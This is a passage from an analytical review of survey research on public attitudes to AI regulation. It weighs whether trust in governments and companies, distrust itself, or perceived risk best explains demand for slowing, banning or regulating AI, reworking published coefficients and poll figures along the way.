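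The prediction fails for bans. Both coefficients are positive, though the one for companies is too small to distinguish from zero. If only relative trust mattered, the two would add up to zero, but they add up to 0.17, more than three standard errors from zero. Company trust predicted less support for bans in Model 2, but the link disappeared once Model 3 accounted for risk. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may matter mostly because it affects how risky people think AI is. People who trusted AI companies more tended to see less danger, with a correlation of −0.39.

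Suppose someone's trust in government is one standard deviation above average, their trust in companies is one standard deviation below average, and they are otherwise average. Their predicted support is 0.16 + 0.14 = 0.30 standard deviations above average for a slowdown, or nearly half a point on the seven-point scale, and 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07 above average for bans, or about a tenth of a point. Someone whose trust in both institutions is one standard deviation above average would be almost exactly average on a slowdown (+0.02) but would support bans more than the first person does (+0.17). On the relative-trust account, the first person should support bans more.

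Few people have such a wide gap in trust. Trust in government and trust in companies correlated at 0.50, so if answers followed a bell curve, about one person in forty would have a gap of two standard deviations or more in the government's favour. A more common gap of one standard deviation goes with 0.15 standard deviations more support for a slowdown. A one standard deviation difference in perceived risk goes with 0.49 standard deviations more support, about three times as much.

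The wording of the questions may explain why the results differed between the two outcomes. Two of the three slowdown questions mention government regulation, so they partly measure whether respondents want the government to act. None of the ban questions names a government, and two propose a global ban.

Some respondents may also have agreed with survey statements out of habit. Although 71% supported regulation to slow AI, 37% agreed when asked if they opposed it, so some people probably agreed with both statements. The slowdown measure partly cancels this tendency because it reverses one answer. The questions about bans are all worded in the same direction, as are many of those about trust and risk, so habitual agreement could make the coefficients for bans too positive.

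### How government trust changes sign

Before any adjustment, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for a slowdown (−0.05) or bans (−0.01). But its coefficients in the regressions are positive, because people who trust government also tend to trust corporations.

Some people trust most institutions, including both government and AI companies, while others trust hardly any. Trust in government is associated with more support for a slowdown, and trust in AI companies with less. These effects roughly cancel, so people who trust both support a slowdown about as much as people who distrust both. The positive link with government trust appears only among people who trust companies equally.

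The correlations show how this works. With government and company trust as the only predictors, the standardised coefficient for government trust is

*b*₁ = (*r*₁ − *r*₂ × *r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

where *r*₁ is the correlation of support with government trust, *r*₂ is its correlation with company trust, and *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the two kinds of trust. For a slowdown, these are −0.05, −0.41 and 0.50. The coefficient is therefore (−0.05 + 0.205) / 0.75, or about +0.21. The matching coefficient for company trust is −0.51.

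The simple correlation of −0.05 is the sum of +0.21 for government trust itself and −0.26 that arises because people who trust government also tend to trust companies (0.50 × −0.51). Statisticians call this suppression, because one predictor hides the relationship between another predictor and the outcome.

Adding trust in AI technology as a third predictor gives +0.23 for government trust, −0.29 for company trust and −0.36 for technology trust. These are close to Model 2's +0.23, −0.27 and −0.37, so the demographic controls make little difference.

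Despite the positive coefficient, people who trust the government and people who distrust it want to slow AI about equally, on average. Before adjusting for anything else, relative trust (government trust minus company trust, each in standard deviations) has a correlation of about 0.36 with support for a slowdown. The correlation is far weaker for government trust alone and slightly stronger for company trust alone, so a pollster with room for only one trust question would learn more by asking about companies.

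### Trust in government or belief in its power

The government measure is the weakest part of the study, because two of its three questions ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Someone could agree that they do and still expect officials to use that power badly. Respondents averaged 4.79 and 4.84 on the two questions about power but only 3.09 on the one about trust.

Bullock and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the single question about trust. In the full model, the coefficient for government trust fell from +0.16 to +0.08 for a slowdown and from +0.12 to +0.08 for bans. Both remained significant at the 5% level. The coefficient for company trust became −0.10 for a slowdown and +0.06 for bans. For a slowdown, the two kinds of trust still have nearly equal and opposite coefficients, but the effects are weaker. The person with high trust in government and low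 trust in companies would now be 0.18 standard deviations above average on a slowdown instead of 0.30, and only 0.02 above average on bans.

Bullock and colleagues defend the longer measure by arguing that people trust a government partly because they think it competent, and that competence is especially relevant to regulating AI. They emphasise that the result kept its direction and stayed significant when they used the single question instead. They take the smaller coefficient to show that perceptions of government competence and power also matter. They caution against overinterpreting the results, since the longer measure may reveal little about trust in government more broadly. Their argument reasonably supports the claim that people who think governments can regulate AI are more likely to want regulation, but it offers less support to the relative-trust account, in which people choose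 the institution they expect to act both competently and in the public interest.

The results also depend on controlling for trust in AI technology, which the equation for relative trust leaves out. A regression with only government trust, company trust and risk, calculated from the published correlations without the demographic controls, gives coefficients of +0.16 for government trust and −0.29 for company trust on support for a slowdown. The coefficient for company trust is then nearly twice as large, which is closer to the uneven result that Pitlik and Kouba found. The coefficients for bans become +0.10 and −0.06, which have the predicted signs but are small. With the single trust question, the coefficient for government trust on a slowdown drops to about +0.04, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

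Whether to control for trust in the technology depends on what causes that trust. If people trust chatbots because they trust the companies that make them, controlling for trust in chatbots removes part of the effect of trust in companies. If good experiences with chatbots lead people to trust the companies, the control is appropriate. A single survey cannot show which is true, and both may be.

Even with better measures of trust, the outcomes studied would be only indirect evidence of whom people want to govern AI. Bullock and colleagues measured trust, risk beliefs and demand for restrictions, but did not ask respondents to choose between state-led and company-led governance. The evidence linking trust to demand for restrictions is also mixed, since Lundgren and Tallberg, who asked about regulation more generally, found no such link.

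The overall level of support is also hard to explain if people simply choose the institution they trust more. On the same trust question, the AIMS survey found average scores of 3.42 out of 7 for companies and 3.09 for governments. Yet a large majority supported government regulation to slow AI, and Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, observed that people favoured government-led regulation despite their low trust in governments. Relative trust may still help explain why some Americans supported a slowdown more strongly than others.

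## The case that distrust itself creates demand for regulation

Long before AI, people wanted regulation even from governments they distrusted. In *Regulation and Distrust*, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) tried to explain why demand for state intervention is often high where government is bad. They argued that people who expect businesses to cheat, pollute or sell dangerous goods want those businesses regulated, even by corrupt officials, because dishonest businesses would do more harm without a regulator.

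This resembles the relative-trust account, since people are still weighing companies against the state. But if only relative trust matters, someone who loses equal amounts of trust in both should want as much regulation as before, whereas according to Aghion and colleagues, they should want more.

### Why voters might accept corrupt regulators

In the model, a share α of the population is civic and the rest are uncivic. Anyone can open a business, which earns its owner an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. Civic owners harm nobody, but each uncivic owner does harm of *e* to society, where *e* is greater than 1, so the harm always exceeds the owner's earnings.

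Voters decide whether to leave business unregulated or let officials control who may enter. Without regulation everyone opens a business, and society's expected output is the average earnings minus the harm:

*A* = 1/2 − (1 − α)*e*

(The full model adds a tiny bonus for civic owners, which only breaks ties.)

With regulation, officials come from the same population, so a share α of them are civic. They cannot tell which owners are civic. Civic officials therefore refuse everyone, while uncivic officials sell permits. A higher bribe earns more per permit but puts off owners who would earn less than it costs, and the most profitable bribe turns out to be 1/2. Civic owners refuse to pay. A business therefore opens only when an uncivic owner who would earn more than 1/2 meets an uncivic official, which makes expected output

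*R* = (1 − α)² × (3/8 − *e*/2)

Suppose each uncivic business does harm of 2. If half the population is civic, output is −0.5 without regulation and about −0.16 with it. Voters are better off with regulation even though half the officials are corrupt and every business that gets a permit is harmful. Even if nobody is civic, regulation cuts the loss from 1.5 to about 0.63, because bribes keep out the less profitable half of businesses. Voters do better without regulation only when more than about 73% of people are civic.

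Regulation also affects how honest people become. In the model, families choose whether to raise civic children, and dishonesty brings no advantage in an unregulated society. Under regulation, a civic person earns nothing, while an uncivic one can expect 3/8 × (1 − α) from permits and bribes. A society can therefore settle into either high trust with little regulation or low trust with heavy regulation. If the model is right, distrust and regulation are correlated because each increases the other.

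Aghion and colleagues' model uses one number, α, for the honesty of both business owners and officials, whereas AI surveys measure trust in companies and governments separately. The model's equations can still be used to work out what would happen if owners and officials differed in honesty. With harm set to 2, officials' honesty affects whether voters do better with regulation only when between about 64% and 75% of owners are civic. Below that range, voters do better with regulation even if every official is corrupt, and above it they do better without regulation even if every official is honest.

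Distrust of companies creates demand for regulation, and distrust of officials usually isn't enough to cancel it. Distrust of government never increases demand by itself, because more honest officials always make regulation more attractive. Distrust of companies increases demand only by making people expect more harm from companies, so a regression that controls for perceived risk could hide this effect.

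### Evidence from economic policy

Aghion and colleagues first compared up to 57 countries, using World Values Survey data collected between 1981 and 2003. They measured distrust as the share of people who said one needs to be very careful in dealing with others. Distrust accounted for 32% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of steps it takes to open a business legally. After controls for income, education and population, a country with ten percentage points more distrustful people had about 15% more steps. Distrust accounted for only 11% of the variation in how strictly countries regulate employment, and that correlation did not hold among poor countries alone.

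The number of steps measures the law, not what the public wants, but public opinion followed a similar pattern. Distrust accounted for 33% of the variation between countries in support for government control of wages. About 92% of Russians supported such control, compared with fewer than half of people in the English-speaking and Nordic countries.

Countries differ in many ways besides trust, so comparing people within the same country is more informative. On a ten-point scale of how much responsibility government should take, people with no confidence in major companies scored 0.198 points higher than others, and people who distrusted strangers scored 0.159 points higher. For people with no confidence in civil servants, the difference was only 0.026, less than its standard error of 0.040, so distrust of officials had little apparent link to how much government people wanted. Even the difference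 for company distrust is small on this scale.

Aghion and colleagues ran a separate regression for each kind of distrust. People who distrust officials often distrust companies too, so this overlap may have hidden a link between distrust of officials and lower demand for regulation, as it may have in the AIMS survey.

A 2006 survey of 28 post-communist countries better supports the claim about distrusted governments. People who distrusted the government were 3.2 percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy may sometimes be preferable to a market economy. For people who distrusted foreign companies, the difference was 7.8 points. However, people who missed communism may have distrusted the governments that replaced it, in which case the preference caused the distrust.

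Changes over time also fit the model. Between 1990 and 2000, after communist states had given up most of their control over business, hostility to competition rose about half a point more on a ten-point scale in those countries than in the richer OECD countries. The economic collapse of the 1990s could have had the same effect, but Aghion and colleagues report that unemployment, growth and inequality explained much less of the change.

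### Trust in companies counts for more

Czeglédi used confidence in government and confidence in companies in the same regression to predict support for state intervention, which he measured with the same three questions as Pitlik and Kouba. He ran the regression separately for each country in each survey wave, for a total of 289 regressions covering 113 countries and about 346,000 people. He then averaged the coefficients, as in a meta-analysis.

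Confidence in companies predicted views on intervention more strongly than confidence in government did. In the five waves that covered more than three countries, the average standardised coefficient for confidence in companies was between −0.04 and −0.08. For confidence in government, it was between −0.01 and +0.02 and never clearly different from zero. Someone with unusually low confidence in both would therefore want slightly more intervention, as Aghion and colleagues predict, but only because of their low confidence in companies. The effect is modest. A difference of one standard deviation in confidence in companies matters about as much as the difference between a secondary education and some higher education.

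Czeglédi's conclusion that only trust in companies matters describes the average well, but not every country. Confidence in government had a statistically significant coefficient in 123 of the 289 regressions, compared with about 14 expected by chance. In 57 of those 123, people who trusted the government more wanted more intervention, as the relative-trust account predicts, while in the other 66 they wanted less. These opposite results largely cancel out, so the average gives little guidance on how trust in government relates to support for intervention in any one country.

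To explain the average, Czeglédi suggests that people do not compare institutions. Economists call judging real markets against an ideal government the "nirvana fallacy", which Czeglédi illustrates with the economist George Stigler's image of a judge who hears the first of two singers and gives the prize to the second without hearing them. On this view, people who distrust companies assume that bad intentions lead to bad results, and overlook how competition can make selfish firms serve their customers. They then call for the state to step in without asking how well it would do. Their trust in government reflects what they think officials intend, not what they expect regulation to cost, so it doesn't affect how much regulation they want.

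Czeglédi tested this by looking at where trust in companies matters most. If people compare institutions, trust in companies should matter most in well-governed countries, where the state is a better alternative. If they commit the nirvana fallacy, he argues, it should matter most in individualist countries, where people value free markets but react more strongly when companies seem to abuse them. Individualism was the better predictor. A difference in individualism about as large as that between the United States and Germany strengthened the coefficient for trust in companies by 0.029, compared with 0.016 for a typical difference in the quality of regulation.

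This evidence is indirect because a country's individualism score does not show whether its people overlook government failure. The asymmetry could also arise without a fallacy. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, voters who weigh both institutions carefully would still respond mainly to how honest they think companies are when dishonest companies do enough harm.

### Distrust and demand in AI polls

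Polls on AI show the same combination of low trust and high demand for regulation. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults between 12 and 18 August 2024, along with a separate group of AI experts. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Among the experts, the figures were 53% and 55%. Yet both groups worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

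These answers may be less contradictory than they look. Someone who wants strict rules but expects weak ones will probably say they lack confidence in the government to regulate effectively. In that case, the wish for regulation causes the distrust. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a science teacher in Utah who was frustrated with President Trump for opposing AI regulation.

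Three American polls from autumn 2026 found even stronger demand for regulation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% supported requiring AI companies to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that two days later Trump announced an agreement under which the industry would police itself. The answers were therefore not a reaction to that agreement.

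In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. But *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. These questions measure trust in politicians, which may differ from trust in a regulatory agency.

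*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California (USC) survey of 2,980 Americans, conducted in October. Of those surveyed, 76% thought the government was doing "too little" to regulate AI. On data centres, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is in society's best interest, and 59% did not trust the national government. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin call distrust of these companies a "key predictor" of wanting regulation, but their only support for this is the 71% figure, which describes the whole sample and so cannot show whether people who distrust the companies are more likely to want regulation.

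### Whether the same people hold both views

Two large majorities must overlap, even if distrust does not create demand for regulation. The table shows the smallest and largest overlaps the published percentages allow, and the overlap expected if the two answers were unrelated.

| Poll | Distrust | Demand | Smallest overlap | If unrelated | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Leaders of AI companies, 74% | Independent safety standards, 86% | 60% | 64% | 74% |
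| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | Big technology companies, 71% | More AI regulation, 76% | 47% | 54% | 71% |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | National government, 59% | More AI regulation, 76% | 35% | 45% | 59% |
| Labow | Both political parties, 39% | Government priority on human control, about 80% | 19% | 31% | 39% |

The published totals from the USC poll imply that between 47% and 71% of respondents both distrusted big technology companies and wanted more AI regulation. If the share was 47%, two-thirds of the respondents who distrusted the companies wanted more regulation, compared with all of the others. If it was 71%, all of the distrustful respondents wanted more regulation, compared with about one in six of the others. The totals are therefore consistent with distrust raising demand for regulation, lowering it or having no effect.

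The Quinnipiac figures show that some people want regulation without distrusting AI leaders. Only 14% did not support independent standards, while 24% trusted the leaders at least somewhat. Even if everyone in that 14% trusted the leaders, about two in five of those who trusted them would still support the standards.

Cross-tabulations, which split the answers to one survey question by the answers to another, would give direct evidence, but the published ones mostly split demand for regulation by attitudes to AI itself. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to maintain safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed. Of those who wanted the rules, 30% trusted AI to make fair decisions, compared with 56% of those who preferred speed. These figures imply that, leaving out anyone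 who was unsure, about 93% of people who did not trust AI chose the rules over speed, as did about 83% of those who trusted it. Distrust of AI goes with more demand for rules, but most people who trust AI want them too.

In a survey of 1,330 people by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 83% of those who felt very negative about AI thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who felt very positive. But a negative view of AI may reflect fear of the technology more than distrust of any institution.

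Pew's results by party come closer to testing the role of trust in government. Republicans and Democrats had equally little confidence in companies, but Republicans had less confidence in the government and were less likely to worry that regulation would be too weak (55% against 64%). If distrust of government created demand for regulation, Republicans should have worried more. But the parties differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence. Pew also found that 60% of university AI experts lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those in private business, while their views of the government were similar. McClain and colleagues do not report whether the university experts worried more about weak regulation, which would have made this a useful comparison.

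Individual-level studies give this account limited support. In Bullock and colleagues' estimates, before any adjustment for risk, someone one standard deviation below average on both kinds of trust would be 0.04 standard deviations above average in support for a slowdown and 0.09 below average in support for bans. Equal distrust of both institutions therefore did not clearly raise demand for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between demand and either kind of trust.

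### Regulation by an independent body

Some people who distrust the government but support AI regulation may want an independent body, rather than the government, to do the regulating, which would make their answers easy to reconcile. The Quinnipiac question allows this reading because it refers to independent standards without specifying who would write or enforce them.

Gallup's results suggest that many people do separate these roles. Vigers and Lall report that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, compared with 48% who wanted the government to do it and 37% who wanted each company to test its own. When asked who should write the rules, 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together, and 16% chose letting each company write its own. Independent experts were not among the reported options for that question. People could choose more than one answer,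 so many may have wanted government rules with independent testing.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked in a survey who should determine how that technology develops. International scientific organisations came first, followed by national regulatory agencies, independent scientific organisations and technology companies. A government agency can evidently rank above an independent body even in a country where most people have little confidence in the government to regulate AI.

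If people choose independent experts over officials because they expect the experts to be more honest or competent, they are choosing the group they trust more, which would support the relative-trust account. This would also fit the model of Aghion and colleagues, in which more honest regulators make regulation more attractive, but it would not show that distrust of government creates demand for regulation.

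An independent body also needs legal power to stop a company from releasing an unsafe system, and that power normally comes from a government. Most Americans seem to accept this. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 US adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky one. At least 69% must therefore have supported both, which is more than three-quarters of those who wanted independent review.

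## The case that beliefs about risk matter more than trust

Someone who thinks AI could do serious harm may want strict rules no matter who writes them. On this view, people's preferences depend mainly on how dangerous they think the technology is, and their trust in governments or companies matters little beyond that. The AIMS survey partly supports this, since perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor in Bullock and colleagues' full model. The broadest evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, which the survey company Dynata ran in seven countries in December 2025.

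### The purpose of the rules and who makes them

Before each set of choices about AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, respondents read a short passage on the benefits and dangers. The policing passage mentioned efficiency and security as benefits, and bias, over-policing and loss of privacy as dangers.

The table shows how much each of the three features changed a proposal's chance of being chosen, in percentage points. A negative number means that respondents were less likely to choose a proposal with that feature.

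| Group of choices | Safety rather than innovation | Government rather than firms | International rather than national |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Workplace | 12.1 | 0.6 (not significant) | 2.2 |
| Policing | 11.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Warfare | 13.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3 (not significant) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0 (not significant) | 1.6 (not significant) | 5.4 |
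| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (not significant) | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (not significant) |

Overall, the purpose of the rules mattered far more than who made them or whether they applied internationally, and those two mattered about equally. The preference for safety was nearly the same in all three domains, but the preference for government varied and was close to zero for the workplace.

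China is the clearest exception. Chinese respondents cared far more about who made the rules than about their purpose, and preferred national rules to international ones. Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by technology firms. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

The effects of the three features roughly add up, so they also show what people would accept in exchange for safety. National safety rules written by technology firms had about a 53% chance of being chosen, compared with about 47% for international innovation rules written by governments, even though the latter had the more popular author and level. Most people did not strongly object to any combination. On the seven-point rating scale, where 4 is neutral, the least popular combination averaged about 4.5 and the most popular about 4.8.

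These results suggest that people care more about what the rules are for than about who writes them, but the design of the experiment probably exaggerates the difference. Each proposal stated its purpose, so respondents who took that statement at face value had less reason to worry about who would write the rules. Outside a survey, people have to guess what a regulator will do, and those who distrust AI companies may prefer government because they expect companies to put innovation or profit first. The experiment found that who writes the rules has a small effect when people already know the purpose, which leaves out one of the main reasons trust could matter.

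The preference for government also depended on how many choices people had already made. Compared with the first set of choices, it was about 4 points stronger in the second and about 3 points stronger in the third. Since it averaged 2.9 points over all three sets, it must have been only about half a point in the first. Respondents may have looked mainly at the purpose at first and considered the author only once the task was familiar. The preference for safety showed no significant change of this kind, so it was probably more settled.

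### Demand for regulation and choice of regulator

People can state a preference for safety rules without believing that AI is dangerous. Lundgren and Tallberg measured that belief separately, before the experiment, by asking respondents to rate AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". They used this rating to measure perceived risk in their regression on agreement that AI requires regulation.

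People who saw AI as more of a risk agreed 0.63 points more strongly, on a seven-point scale, than people who saw it as more of an opportunity. The difference between people with high and low trust was 0.12 points for trust in government and 0.13 for trust in technology firms, and neither was clearly different from zero. Trust could still have a small effect, since the 95% confidence interval for government trust runs from about −0.03 to 0.28, but even the upper end is less than half the difference for risk. This is much better evidence than Zhang and Dafoe's null result from 2018, because their regression probably left out the trust ratings.

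Both trust coefficients are positive, so they give no sign that distrust of technology firms raises demand for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a second version of the model, which predicted only whether people agreed at least somewhat that AI requires regulation. In that version, the odds of agreeing were about 1.3 times as high for people with high trust in technology firms as for people with low trust, a statistically significant difference. In the AIMS survey, by contrast, the link with company trust was negative.

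Perceived risk was a better predictor than trust, but not a strong one. High education and high income were each associated with about as much extra support for regulation as high perceived risk was. The simple correlation between perceived risk and support was only 0.11, so perceived risk accounts for about 1% of the variation in support. The link was much stronger in the AIMS survey, probably because its questions were about slowing or banning AI. People excited about AI can easily agree that it needs regulation, but they have good reason to oppose a ban.

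The risk question may also have weakened the link, because it put risk and opportunity at opposite ends of one scale. Someone who expected AI to cure diseases but also thought it could cause a catastrophe had no suitable answer. People who chose the middle option, "neither an opportunity nor a risk", supported regulation 0.21 points less than the optimists did, and many of them may have had no opinion about AI. Differences between countries also weaken the overall correlation, since Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and the most supportive of regulating it.

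Respondents who saw AI as a risk had a much stronger preference for safety over innovation, as Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted. So did those who thought its consequences were unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly. Beliefs about risk were weaker predictors of whether people wanted government or firms to regulate AI.

Trust did correlate with the choice of regulator. People who trust government preferred it more strongly. The half of the sample with more confidence in technology companies preferred government less strongly than the other half, but still leaned slightly towards it. Lundgren and Tallberg show these results only in charts, but the overall figure limits how large the difference for company trust can be. If the two halves are about equal in size, their preferences for government must average 2.9 points. Since the high-trust half was above zero, the low-trust half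 cannot have been much above 5.8, so the halves differed by less than about 6 points.

This is the most direct published test of whether trust predicts the choice between public and private regulation, and it gives the relative-trust account some support, but the test is weak. Lundgren and Tallberg do not report whether the halves differed by more than chance, and they did not compare each person's trust in government with their trust in companies. They also pooled respondents from all seven countries, so the halves may differ in nationality as well as in trust.

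A comparison by social position suggests that people do not prefer government only for safety. Respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job had an 8.6-point stronger preference for government than respondents with none of these, but an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety over innovation. If safety were the only reason to prefer government, their preference for government should have been weaker too.

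### Which risk people have in mind

A single question about risk in general can also hide differences between particular worries. Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024) studied three such worries in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*. Their data came from the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, and covered 7,855 people in ten European countries who answered in November 2019.

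The survey asked people which statement they agreed with most about how to ensure that AI is developed ethically. Most (58%) said "public policy intervention is needed", 18% said that AI providers could deal with the issues themselves, and 24% chose neither. Because the question offered a choice between government action and self-regulation, it measures views on who should govern AI more directly than the outcomes in the AIMS survey do.

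Respondents also said which consequences of AI concerned them. Wilczek and colleagues ran a separate regression for each concern, controlling for age, gender, education, political ideology, internet use and some country characteristics. They report the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that people with the concern had higher odds of choosing the option than people without it, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds.

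| Concern about AI | Share concerned | Odds ratio, government regulation | Odds ratio, industry self-regulation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody to complain to when there are problems (lack of accountability) | 39% | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Unclear who is responsible, for example after a self-driving car accident (lack of responsibility) | 50% | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| Discrimination, for example in recruitment or lending | 44% | 2.09 | 0.85 |

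For someone with an 18% chance of choosing self-regulation, worry about a lack of accountability would lower that chance to about 14%, while worry about unclear responsibility would raise it to about 24%. For someone with a 58% chance of choosing government, worry about discrimination would raise that chance to about 74%.

All three worries were associated with more support for government regulation, but worry about unclear responsibility was also associated with more support for self-regulation. Wilczek and colleagues suggest that people think either government or industry could settle who is responsible for what, but that they cannot rely on industry when they need someone to hold to account. This is plausible, since a company could publish clear rules about which staff are responsible for an AI system and still ignore public complaints.

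A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that people who had thought about AI enough to worry about self-driving cars were also more likely to have a view on regulation. A worry can raise the odds of both options only if people who have it are less likely to choose neither. The published correlations imply that about 18% of people worried about unclear responsibility chose neither option, compared with about 30% of everyone else.

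Excluding people who chose neither shows more clearly how much the worries affected the choice of governor. Among the rest, about 75% of people worried about unclear responsibility chose government, compared with 79% of others. The figures were about 81% and 74% for lack of accountability, and about 81% and 73% for discrimination. These estimates do not adjust for age or other characteristics. They suggest that the type of worry mattered, but that most people in every group wanted government to act.

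The survey recorded which worries people had but not how serious they thought each one was. People who named one of the three worries were slightly less likely to name either of the others. The regressions therefore mostly compare people who had different worries, rather than worried people with unworried ones.

Wilczek and colleagues also did not measure trust, so their results cannot show that risk beliefs predict the choice independently of it. Someone who expects to have nobody to complain to may already distrust AI companies, so this "risk" may partly measure trust. The study also confuses trust with preference when it cites Zhang and Dafoe for the claim that Americans prefer industry-led regulation, because their survey asked only how much confidence people had in each institution.

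Wilczek and colleagues, who were mainly interested in national culture, found that worries about accountability and responsibility were more common in countries that score high on uncertainty avoidance, an index of how threatened people feel by ambiguous or unfamiliar situations. But this finding rests on only four pairs of countries. The regressions also controlled for five types of media system, each represented by two countries, so the estimate comes from differences within pairs such as France and Italy. The fifth pair, the United Kingdom and Ireland, doesn't contribute because the two countries have identical scores on the index.

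Experiments that vary the risks people read about give firmer evidence that those risks affect demand for restrictions. Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, asked 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China to choose which of two algorithms the law should prohibit. The algorithms varied at random in seven ways, including how many jobs they threatened, how many they created, whether they discriminated and whether they collected data without consent. Both the economic and the ethical features strongly affected people's choices. Fear of unemployment can therefore lead people to want a ban even when an algorithm is otherwise fair and transparent.

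However, Ehret did not vary who would impose the ban. The respondents came from opt-in online panels, and in India they were mostly young, urban and educated, so the results may not describe whole countries. Economic worries can also work against regulation, since someone who believes that AI is dangerous can still oppose rules that seem too expensive. Gallego and Kuo, in *Preferences over AI Regulation*, surveyed people in six countries in 2024 and found that arguments about AI's risks, the costs of regulation and alternatives to government could all change support for regulation. In most policy areas, mentioning the costs reduced support the most.

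### Whether trust shapes beliefs about risk

People may see AI as dangerous because they distrust those who build or regulate it. If so, evidence that risk beliefs matter is also indirect evidence that trust matters.

The psychologist Michael Siegrist proposed that trust affects acceptance of gene technology indirectly. In his model, people who trust the institutions and researchers that use or regulate the technology see larger benefits and smaller risks, and these perceptions determine whether they accept it. Siegrist (2001), in *Poorer European Countries are Less Concerned about Biotechnology than Richer Countries*, explains this by the familiar argument that people who know little about a technology rely on sources they trust. Trust could easily affect acceptance of AI in the same way, if people's view of the danger depends on whether they believe the companies' assurances.

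If the model is right, controlling for risk could hide much of trust's effect. Suppose that one standard deviation more trust in AI companies lowers perceived risk by 0.4 standard deviations, and that one standard deviation more perceived risk raises support for state-led governance by 0.5. Trust then lowers support by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 through risk beliefs. Suppose it also lowers support by 0.1 for other reasons, such as a belief that companies will look after their customers, so that the total effect is −0.3. A regression without risk would estimate this total correctly, but one that holds risk constant would give −0.1 and miss two-thirds of the effect.

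Now suppose the influence runs the other way, and people decide that AI is dangerous, perhaps after reading about an accident, and then lose trust in the companies that make it. A one-standard-deviation increase in perceived risk lowers trust by 0.4 and raises support for state-led governance by 0.5, while trust itself still lowers support by 0.1. Risk is now a common cause of low trust and high support, so a regression that omits it would again give −0.3 for trust, three times the real effect. A regression that holds risk constant would correctly give −0.1.

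| | Trust shapes risk beliefs | Risk beliefs shape trust |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient for trust, risk left out | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Coefficient for trust, risk held constant | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Actual effect of trust on support | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Statisticians call the first case mediation and the second confounding. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) shows that the two are statistically identical and differ only in their causal explanation, so no regression on a single survey can distinguish them, however large the sample. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* therefore advises researchers to state their assumed causal model before they analyse the data.

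If a scandal cut trust in AI companies by one standard deviation, support for state-led governance would rise by 0.3 standard deviations in the first case but by only 0.1 in the second. If trust and risk beliefs affect each other, the true figure is somewhere in between.

The AIMS survey has the same ambiguity. When Bullock and colleagues controlled for perceived risk, the coefficient for company trust on support for a slowdown fell by about half. If Siegrist's model is right, the coefficient before this control is closer to the full effect of trust, and about half of that effect works through risk beliefs. If people instead distrust AI companies because they fear AI, the smaller coefficient after the control is the better estimate. Both accounts predict the drop, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

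Controlling for risk can also make trust look more important. In the seven-country survey, people who trusted technology firms tended to see less risk in AI, with a correlation of −0.37. In a regression calculated from the published correlations, with government trust and company trust as the only predictors of support for regulation, company trust has a standardised coefficient of about 0.02. Adding perceived risk, which has a coefficient of about 0.15, raises the company trust coefficient to about 0.07. If trust shapes risk beliefs, trust in firms reduces demand for regulation by making AI seem safer and increases it slightly for some other reason, and the two effects nearly cancel. The coefficients are small and the regression ignores differences between countries, but they show that the effect of controlling for risk on the trust coefficient depends on the survey.

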